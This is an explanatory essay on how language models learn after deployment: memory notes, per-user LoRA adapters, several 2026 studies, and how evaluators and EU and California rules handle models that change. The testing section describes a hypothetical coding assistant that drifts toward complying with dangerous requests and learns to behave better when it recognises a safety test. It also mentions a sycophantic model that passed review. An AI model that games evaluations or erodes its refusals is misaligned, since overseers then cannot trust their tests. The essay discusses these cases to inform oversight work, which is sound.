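Suppose an editor at a small travel magazine uses a model to draft short articles. The magazine spells out numbers up to a hundred and doesn't explain why a quotation is funny, but nobody has written these rules down. The model writes "42 steps" and follows a ferry captain's joke with a sentence about his dry humour. The editor changes the number and cuts the sentence. After four or five such edits, the drafts improve, as Patel found when he rewrote paragraphs of his own essays, but the improvement is gone in the next conversation.

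The developer could train part of this lesson into a new release. The number rule should stay out of the shared weights, because plenty of publications print "42". But many users probably dislike having jokes explained, and if enough of them complain, the developer could train the next version to do it less. The editor would pay nothing extra but might wait months, and the developer would see the edits only if the account's privacy settings allowed it. A release could also help indirectly by making the model better at working out any publication's style from examples.

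A memory file would contain the number rule by the next request. The rule takes about ten tokens, and the editor can read, correct or delete it. The rule about jokes is harder to write, because "Don't explain quotations" might lead the model to leave a foreign phrase untranslated. The system could save before-and-after passages instead, but 200 of them at 300 tokens each total 60,000 tokens. If the model reads them all on 50 requests a day, it processes 3 million extra tokens daily. Searching for the few passages most like the current draft requires much less processing, though the search can miss the relevant one.

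For a personal weight update, the model would be trained overnight on the same 200 edits. It could then follow the house style, perhaps including habits the editor couldn't describe, without reading any examples. But somebody has to run the training, store the new weights, check that nothing else has broken, and repeat the work when the developer changes the base model. If the magazine later decides to print "42", the editor can't simply delete the old rule from the weights.

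The editor should therefore start with a memory file. Personal weights are worthwhile only if much of the style can't be conveyed by rules or examples in the prompt, and if training captures that part.

### What an agent can learn from its own notes

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much notes help a model whose weights never change. Their agents handled customer service for a simulated bank. Each of the 97 tasks was a conversation with a customer played by another model, and an agent succeeded if it left the bank's database in the right state. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 policy documents, which every agent could search.

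The agents went through all the tasks four times. In one condition they kept no notes. In another, an agent found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, then wrote itself a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". After a failure it could record only what to avoid. In the third condition, an agent that failed also received the correct sequence of actions, which is closer to what the editor provides. The researchers ran only two of the conditions on Claude Sonnet 5, to save money.

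| Model | Feedback it could learn from | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

The averages include the first round, when the agents tried each task for the first time and had feedback only on the tasks before it. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Corrections taught the agents more than verdicts did, as they had in Meta's chatbot experiments of 2022. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without notes, it solved 22 with corrections but only five with verdicts alone. But after solving a task, Mistral solved it again in the next round more often with verdicts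 (88% of the time) than with corrections (65%), perhaps because the tasks it solved with corrections included harder ones.

The notes also worked for a different model. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5's rose to 31.4% with Mistral's. This is useful when developers keep releasing new versions, because users can move their notes to the next model but usually can't move personal weights.

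However, the agents were repeating the same tasks, and their notes didn't help with new ones. By the end of the first round, an agent had lessons from dozens of other tasks, but its success rate in that round was about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. They ran each condition only once, the feedback was always correct, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. For the editor, the result is more encouraging about numbers, which come up in every article in much the same form, than about jokes, which are different each time.

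Agents also need to write their notes carefully. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system lost 60% of the facts in its context when it summarised them, which fits Patel's experience with Claude Code. They had their own agents write one rule per conversation and copy any decisive values exactly.

### Why few users have their own weights

One obstacle is that a single person supplies little data. The editor might make a few hundred corrections a year, and some will contradict each other. Even measuring the result is hard, since one programmer would take years to produce enough interactions to detect a 3% improvement. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that predicts memory will replace weight updates for most purposes, argues that training on so little data usually leads to either catastrophic forgetting or an update too small to matter.

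Serving a separate model to each user is another obstacle. A provider normally loads one set of weights onto its chips and uses it to answer many people's requests together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, points out that the provider loses this efficiency if every user has different weights. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, so separate copies for a thousand customers would need a thousand terabytes, and the provider would have to keep swapping them on and off its chips.

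Personal updates can also cause the same forgetting as shared ones, but nobody runs a lab's full set of tests on one editor's copy. If the magazine's staff share weights trained on the editor's drafts, the model might also reproduce part of an unpublished interview for a colleague who shouldn't see it. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a survey of startups, adds that companies will want to know how to audit an update, detect poisoned feedback and restore the earlier weights.

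The usual compromise is a LoRA adapter. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers, $x$, into another. Ordinary training would change the whole matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$h=Wx+BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, each of the thousand customers of a terabyte-sized model would need about 4 gigabytes. The provider can calculate $Wx$ for all customers' requests together and add each customer's small $BAx$ separately. It can also undo all of a customer's training by removing the adapter.

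LoRA reduces the compute and storage that personal weights need, but it doesn't produce more feedback or identify which feedback to trust. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy feature. He saw the gap between this and human learning as one of degree, since models learn less from each example and are worse at judging whether they have done something well. Two experiments later in 2026 addressed what a model should learn from a piece of feedback and who should judge it.

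### How far a lesson should spread

A single message from the editor can contain a factual correction, a style instruction and a new request: "The ferry leaves at nine, not eight. Spell out the numbers. And could you draft the newsletter too?" *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) described a system that splits such messages into parts and treats each part differently.

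Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be all the fully acceptable answers to task $x$, and $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ those that also satisfy comment $c$. The system sorts the comments as follows:

- A comment is a Fix if $\mathcal{V}(x;c)=\mathcal{V}(x)$, so that every acceptable answer has to satisfy it. The departure time is a Fix.
- A comment is a Spec if some acceptable answers satisfy it and others don't. Spelling out the numbers is a Spec, because an article that prints "42" could still be a good article.
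- Anything else is Null, including the request for a newsletter, and the system learns nothing from it.

The system trains two LoRA adapters on the same fixed model. The first learns from Fixes and changes how the model answers by default. Its training resembles Cursor's textual feedback, since it moves the model's probabilities towards those it has when given the correction. The second adapter learns from Specs. It takes the task and the finished answer as input, then either leaves the answer unchanged or writes a short instruction for one revision.

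Li and colleagues tested the system on MemoryBench, a benchmark that simulates users' feedback and then measures performance on new requests. The average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 55.9, and that of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model rose from 49.8 to 53.2. The best scores from other training methods were 49.6 and 49.3, respectively.

Four systems that stored past interactions as memories scored between 43.0 and 48.1, worse than the unmodified models. Tablan and colleagues had found that memory helped a great deal, but their agents repeated old tasks, while MemoryBench uses new ones. Together, these results suggest that memories help a model reuse known solutions but are much less reliable for improving it in general.

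The researchers also tried training the default adapter on Specs as well as Fixes. The Ministral model then scored 51.1, compared with 51.4 when they threw the Specs away, so turning people's preferences into default behaviour was no better than ignoring them. The second adapter needed examples of when to do nothing. Without them, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

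Real feedback was less useful than simulated feedback. Another model rated the feedback as fully usable in 97% of MemoryBench tasks, but in only 50% of tasks from real conversations. Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the real comments as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. Training the Ministral model on this material raised its IFEval score by 3.8 points, but raised its win rate on new requests from the same collection by only about one point.

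The second adapter limits a lesson to a type of task, regardless of who sends the request. If two magazines with opposite rules send the same request, it will treat them alike unless the request says which magazine the article is for. The editor would still need a note, or an adapter trained only on the magazine's own edits.

### Training every night on one user's reactions

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model has its own LoRA adapter and trains it every night. The models were very small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. In the main experiments, the smaller one worked as a shopping assistant for a simulated user and attempted 30 purchases a day. After each attempt, the user reacted in words, and a judge decided whether the attempt was good enough to learn from. At night, the model trained its adapter on the chosen attempts,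 mixed with recent lessons. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some a year long.

When the model's work was judged by the true outcome, its score on 50 separate test purchases rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 in a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Adding the user's reaction to the model's own judgment didn't prevent the decline. In five runs that used both, each a year long, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. Four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, also lost much of their gains within two weeks.

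Kongsilp then had a second small model judge each exchange by reading only the user's messages. This judge never changed during a run, so the shopping assistant couldn't influence how it judged. But some of the simulated users were polite about failures. One who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The judge gave this its top score. Three of five assistants trained on such thanks on the first night, almost stopped buying anything, and never recovered.

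A revised judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. With this judge, four of five assistants scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. Their scores still fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The stricter judge accepted about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when acceptance depended on the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

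Customers can also give wrong feedback in good faith. In a second set of experiments, the models served airline and shop customers who couldn't see whether an agent had changed their booking correctly. In about 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It fell to 13% even when the lessons were chosen by true outcome. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, and the model got much worse at telecoms tasks, which it never practised.

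Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night's lessons are better evidence, because every model starts at about the same level. Of 20 assistants with a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less.

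Computing power and data were smaller obstacles here than is usually assumed. A night's training for the shopping assistant took a few minutes on one chip, and seven of the eight assistants that learned from between one and seven accepted attempts reached scores of 34 to 61. However, they mostly learned to finish a purchase before running out of steps. The model completed a purchase on 19% of the tests before training and 99% afterwards, but the quality of its purchases hardly changed. A house style is subtler, and larger models may judge their own work better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful personal adapter for the editor. It does suggest that a message such as "Thanks, I'll finish this one myself" should never count as approval.

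### Building learning into the model

Other researchers want to avoid a separate training session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a design from Google Research in which part of the network changes its own weights as it processes input. When the input is surprising, the model makes a small update to store it, and older memories gradually decay. A trained Titans model could find and combine facts scattered through a million tokens with more than 90% accuracy. A later design called Hope updates different parts of the network at different speeds, so new information can pass into the parts that update more slowly.

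The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest built entirely on Hope had 1.3 billion. Both are tiny by commercial standards. Both designs also make the serving problem worse, because the weights start to differ between users during a conversation. According to the essay, the first uses will probably be updates calculated in advance and shared by many people, which would again be a kind of release.

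Learning can also be split between context and weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats an optimised prompt as fast weights and the model's parameters as slow ones. The prompt holds the details of a task, so the parameters don't have to change as much. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the data required by reinforcement learning on the weights alone. The models also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less KL divergence, and learned a second task better. The magazine's equivalent would be to keep the number rule in a note and use training only for the taste in jokes.

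### What companies offer

As of December 2026, no leading assistant appears to change its weights for individual users. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein reported in November that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Neither method changes the weights. The article introduces First Person Labs, a seven-month-old startup that wants to make models more personal than this.

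It has many competitors. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose core business is some form of learning from use. Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, formerly of the AI company Cohere, raised $50 million for Adaption Labs (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). NeoCognition raised $40 million for agents that specialise through experience (The Next Web, *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents*). Engram says on its website that its models are "always training", a phrase its founders discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Noeri has raised $110 million to build many small models, each suited to a place, a group of people or a problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter that Noeri has given few technical details.

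Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, has the most radical plan. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. He wants an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his design, in which every component keeps learning and the system adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight. Separate rates might let some weights change quickly while others preserve old knowledge. Sutton believes catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but Oak Lab has not yet shown this in a system that could replace a language model.

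Gradient Flow predicts that memory and revised instructions will spread first, because they are cheap and people can inspect and reverse them. It expects regular weight updates to start in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Cursor's training of Composer fits that description, though its updates go to everyone who uses the model.

The two approaches may also become harder to tell apart. A commenter on Patel's essay who helped write the forecast *AI 2027* described a gradual route to deployment-time learning. In that forecast, developers add another round of training every week and then every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. These shared updates could eventually feel immediate, but to follow opposite rules for two magazines, the model would still need notes or an adapter for each.

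| | Staged update | Memory | Deployment-time weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of feedback | Many users, staff and partners | One user's or organisation's corrections, files and results | Usually one user's reactions, or the results of the system's own work |
| Delay | From five hours at Cursor to several months | Usually by the next conversation | Overnight in Kongsilp's experiments; during reading in Titans |
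| Scope | Everyone who uses the model | One user or organisation, though other models can read the same notes | One user, device or organisation |
| Testing | The developer tests one checkpoint before release | People can read the notes, but nobody can test every combination of notes and model | Every set of weights needs its own tests |
| Reversibility | The developer can restore the old checkpoint for everyone, but can't easily remove one lesson | The user can edit or delete one note | The user or provider can remove an adapter or restore an earlier copy, but can't easily remove one lesson |

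## 2026: testing and regulating models that change

In a staged update, training stops before testing starts, so evaluators can examine the same weights that users will receive. Their findings apply until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this matters by comparing two versions of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot.

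The fixed and continually updated versions of CodeBot pass the same tests before release. Both refuse to write malware, give limited help with known security flaws, and write secure code by default. The fixed version keeps its weights until a staged update replaces it with CodeBot v2, which the developer has also tested. The continually updated version changes its weights whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so after six months people are using a model that nobody has tested.

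That model could have become less safe without anyone attacking it. When refused, some users reply that they are security professionals who need the code for a legitimate test. Many are telling the truth, so if the model learned from user satisfaction, training would usually reward it for giving in, and it would refuse less and less. It could also pick up hacking techniques from security researchers, or learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave better there than elsewhere. Safety training offers no special protection, because its effects are stored in the same weights that the updates change.

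These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Oxford piece acknowledges that continual learning at scale hasn't reached frontier models. The same pressures also affect staged updates, since developers may train on the same complaints about refusals. With a staged update, however, somebody can test the result before users get it. This helps only if the tests cover the right fault, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a sycophantic model passed its review. Cursor's Composer falls between the two CodeBots, because Cursor updates its weights based on users' reactions but each checkpoint has to pass a set of tests.

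### Small changes that add up

Safety, like a benchmark score, can decline gradually over successive updates. Suppose a developer measures harmful compliance, the share of dangerous requests that a model helps with. It compares each update only with the previous version and blocks any that raises the rate by more than one percentage point. If the original version helps with 2% of these requests and each of the next 20 updates adds one point, all 20 pass, and the last version helps with 22%.

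If $h_k$ is the rate after update $k$ and $d_i$ is the change made by update $i$, then

$$h_{20}-h_0=\sum_{i=1}^{20} d_i\le 20\times 1=20\ \text{points}$$

At one update every five hours, this would take just over four days.

A second limit, on the total rise since the original version, would prevent this. If no version may be more than three percentage points above the original, the fourth update reaches 6% and fails. The larger difference is also easier to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 3,800 test requests for each version. Detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes only about 370 for each version.

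The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a general form of this rule, called drift bounds. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Nobody has a mature way to measure that distance. Measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests wouldn't be enough, because a model could keep refusing 98% of dangerous requests while giving much more useful help with the other 2%.

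The developer will also sometimes want to replace the reference version, for instance after deliberately making the model less preachy, but should do so only after a full evaluation. If it adopts each new checkpoint as the reference, it will again be comparing each version only with the one before.

### When the weights stay the same

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. A system can adapt to its context during one session, save information for later sessions, or change its own parameters. Many products already do the first two, and a series of messages within one session can gradually make a model less likely to refuse requests.

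The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats memory separately, because stored text is easier to remove than a pattern in the weights. Easier removal helps with repairs but not with testing, because an evaluator who starts each conversation with an empty memory learns little about how the model behaves with a year of one user's notes, or with a new tool that lets it send email.

### Evaluating trajectories

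Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators of systems that keep adapting to study how behaviour changes over time instead of taking a single snapshot at release. At each point, evaluators would estimate a behavioural profile, which covers the system's capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how honest it is or how readily it refuses). They would then ask how likely ordinary use is to produce a dangerous profile, how easily an attacker could push a safe system into one, and how a particular copy's profile is likely to change.

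To find out, evaluators would build what the paper calls trajectory elicitation sandboxes. Many copies of a system would work through long series of sessions with scripted or simulated users, some hostile. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and run ordinary capability and safety tests. Switching off learning also addresses the Oxford piece's warning that a model tested continuously might learn to pass the tests. The records would then serve as training data for a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy's profile will change. Developers could pause or reverse the learning if the forecast looked bad or became too uncertain.

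Suppose evaluators put 1,000 copies of CodeBot through six simulated months and none becomes dangerous. If the simulated users closely resemble real ones, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of copies would become dangerous (3 divided by the number of copies tested). Among a million users with a copy each, that still allows for about 3,000 dangerous copies. An attacker would also choose inputs that the simulation had missed.

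Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that two properties of complex systems could defeat the plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If $\Delta_0$ is the initial difference between two copies and $\lambda$ its rate of growth, the difference after time $t$ is roughly

$$\Delta(t)\approx\Delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

If the difference doubles every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only 3.3 days. The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors. Every copy in the sandbox could settle into a harmless pattern even though a rare series of inputs would lead to a harmful one. Testers can prove that either problem exists by finding one example, but they can't rule it out with any number of good runs.

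The paper doesn't establish how common these problems are in real systems and calls for experiments on current products to find out. It also suggests making systems easier to predict, for example by limiting how much experience they can accumulate before someone checks them.

A staged update already has such a limit, and Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their main subject because these don't adapt continuously and by themselves. But a developer could apply part of the proposal to a model line with little effort by running the same tests on every version and publishing the whole series of results, as OpenAI did with its emotional-reliance scores for three versions of ChatGPT's default model.

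### Learning without changing the released file

Another approach is to keep the certified version available while the model learns. *In-Cell Learning*, whose third version is dated 1 September 2026, assumes that the main drawback of learning in deployment is lost certification, not computing time, and tests a way to avoid that loss. Kongsilp's short overnight training runs are at least consistent with that assumption for small models.

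The method relies on rounding. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. Suppose the nearest available values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 is then stored as 0.20, and the paper calls that interval a cell. In-cell learning leaves 0.20 in the released file and uses a small separate file to move the working weight to, say, 0.22. Because 0.22 still rounds to 0.20, the released file stays the same, and deleting the small file restores the original model.

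If $\hat w$ is the stored value, $M$ the distance to the nearer edge of the cell (less a small safety margin) and $u$ a number that training can adjust, the working weight is

$$w=\hat w+M\tanh(u)$$

The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so training can't push the weight out of its cell.

The researchers used the method to teach published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts. In two other runs, they taught an 8-billion-weight model six sets of facts in a row while replaying old material. In both runs, the model ended with at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But the share of a new set that it absorbed fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other.

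Each lesson uses up some of the room in the cells, so after every second set the researchers rounded the working weights to create a new file, which they call a major version. The rounding changed about a third of the stored codes in the 8-billion-weight model. Certification would have to start again with each major version, so the method makes new files less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

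A model's behaviour can change even when its file does not. The researchers say that tests of the original model don't carry over to the updated one. In one failed run, every weight stayed inside its cell, yet perplexity reached 2.1 million, which means the model no longer worked as a language model. Over a full cycle of six lessons, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, fell by 13.7 points.

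The method does allow the tested version to be restored exactly, and it limits how far each weight can move. The experiments mostly taught facts, so they don't show whether a model could safely learn new behaviour this way. The paper also leaves open how to run the updated model as efficiently as the compressed original, and whether the cycle can continue indefinitely.

### European rules

EU rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) address when a changed model becomes a new one.

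According to the law firm's summary in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer builds on the same large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never counts as a new model. If GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all came from one pretraining run, they would be a single model under the guidelines.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to reach this threshold, but Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model. If Cursor did the same with Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it would be well above the threshold.

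Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly altered a model's capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the original training compute.

An update that belongs to an existing model's lifecycle is still subject to testing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the law, covers models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Afterwards they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can be based on time, training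 compute or the number of people with access, among other things.

The code sometimes requires another full assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies, says one is needed when something has "materially undermined" the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, or a riskier use of the model could do this. Signatories can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

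The code applies to models, not to whole AI systems, but signatories recognise that their assessments should account for the software around a model as far as they can foresee it. A new memory feature or tool could therefore matter to an assessment even if the weights stay the same.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's *SB 53*, enacted on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new model of this size, and do the same for any "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The National Law Review lists this duty as already in effect. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage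 in one incident.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with this law, but the framework doesn't define the phrase or give a figure for what counts as a material change in capabilities.

SB 53 keeps a running total of a model's training compute, but not of changes in its behaviour. The total includes the original run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. For example, a model that starts at $9.9\times10^{25}$ operations and uses $10^{22}$ more in each five-hour update reaches the $10^{26}$ threshold after 100 updates, or about three weeks.

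### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits the company to publishing its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

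Whether gradual change would trigger the separate analysis depends on which updates Anthropic has already published analyses of. If it hasn't analysed any of the small updates, they all count towards the difference from the last analysed model. If each update gets a brief analysis in its system card, each is compared only with the one before it, and a series of small gains might never count as significant. The regular Risk Reports would still cover the result. The trigger for public releases also concerns capability, so a model that had only become easier to talk into doing something dangerous wouldn't meet it.

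In the framework it published on 28 May 2026, OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). For its most capable models covered by EU law, the company decides every six months whether to update its safety report. It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. A company that releases better models every few weeks could often use the last exception, although OpenAI also publishes safety results when a model launches. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't promise to do so for every update.

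### Applying the rules to updates

Take a model large enough for both laws to apply, and suppose that its original developer updates it either every five hours or in numbered releases:

| Rule or policy | Five-hour checkpoint | Numbered release |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Same model | Same model, unless it comes from a new large pretraining run |
| EU code | Lighter tests at chosen trigger points; full assessment if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | The same for an update; full assessment before a new model goes on the market |
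| SB 53 | Report only if the developer considers it substantially modified | Report if the model is new or the developer considers it substantially modified |
| Anthropic's policy | Covered by the next Risk Report; separate analysis if significantly more capable | The same |
| OpenAI's framework | Lighter tests possible; new assessment if capabilities materially change | The same, with safety results published at launch |

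A single five-hour checkpoint changes so little that it would rarely trigger any requirement, but a developer on that schedule could release about 876 checkpoints between two six-monthly checks. SB 53 requires a report for a substantially modified version of an "existing" model, but it is unclear whether "existing" refers to the checkpoint from five hours earlier or the version in the last report. Under the first reading, the 20 updates that raised harmful compliance from 2% to 22% might never require a report. The second reading compares each checkpoint with a fixed reference and is safer for a developer to adopt.

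Numbered releases are more likely to prompt a fresh assessment, partly because the developer is already preparing an announcement and a system card. But the number has no legal force, and a developer could give a modest update a new number while keeping the old one for a larger change.

Most faults that users complain about fall outside these rules. An update that misreads the bookkeeper's dates, flatters people or gets worse at Hindi doesn't create a risk of mass casualties. Developers still choose their own tests for those regressions.

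Learning on users' own copies would raise harder questions about responsibility than staged updates do. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should be liable. With a staged update, whether every five hours or twice a year, the company that trains the new weights also decides to release them and can test them first.
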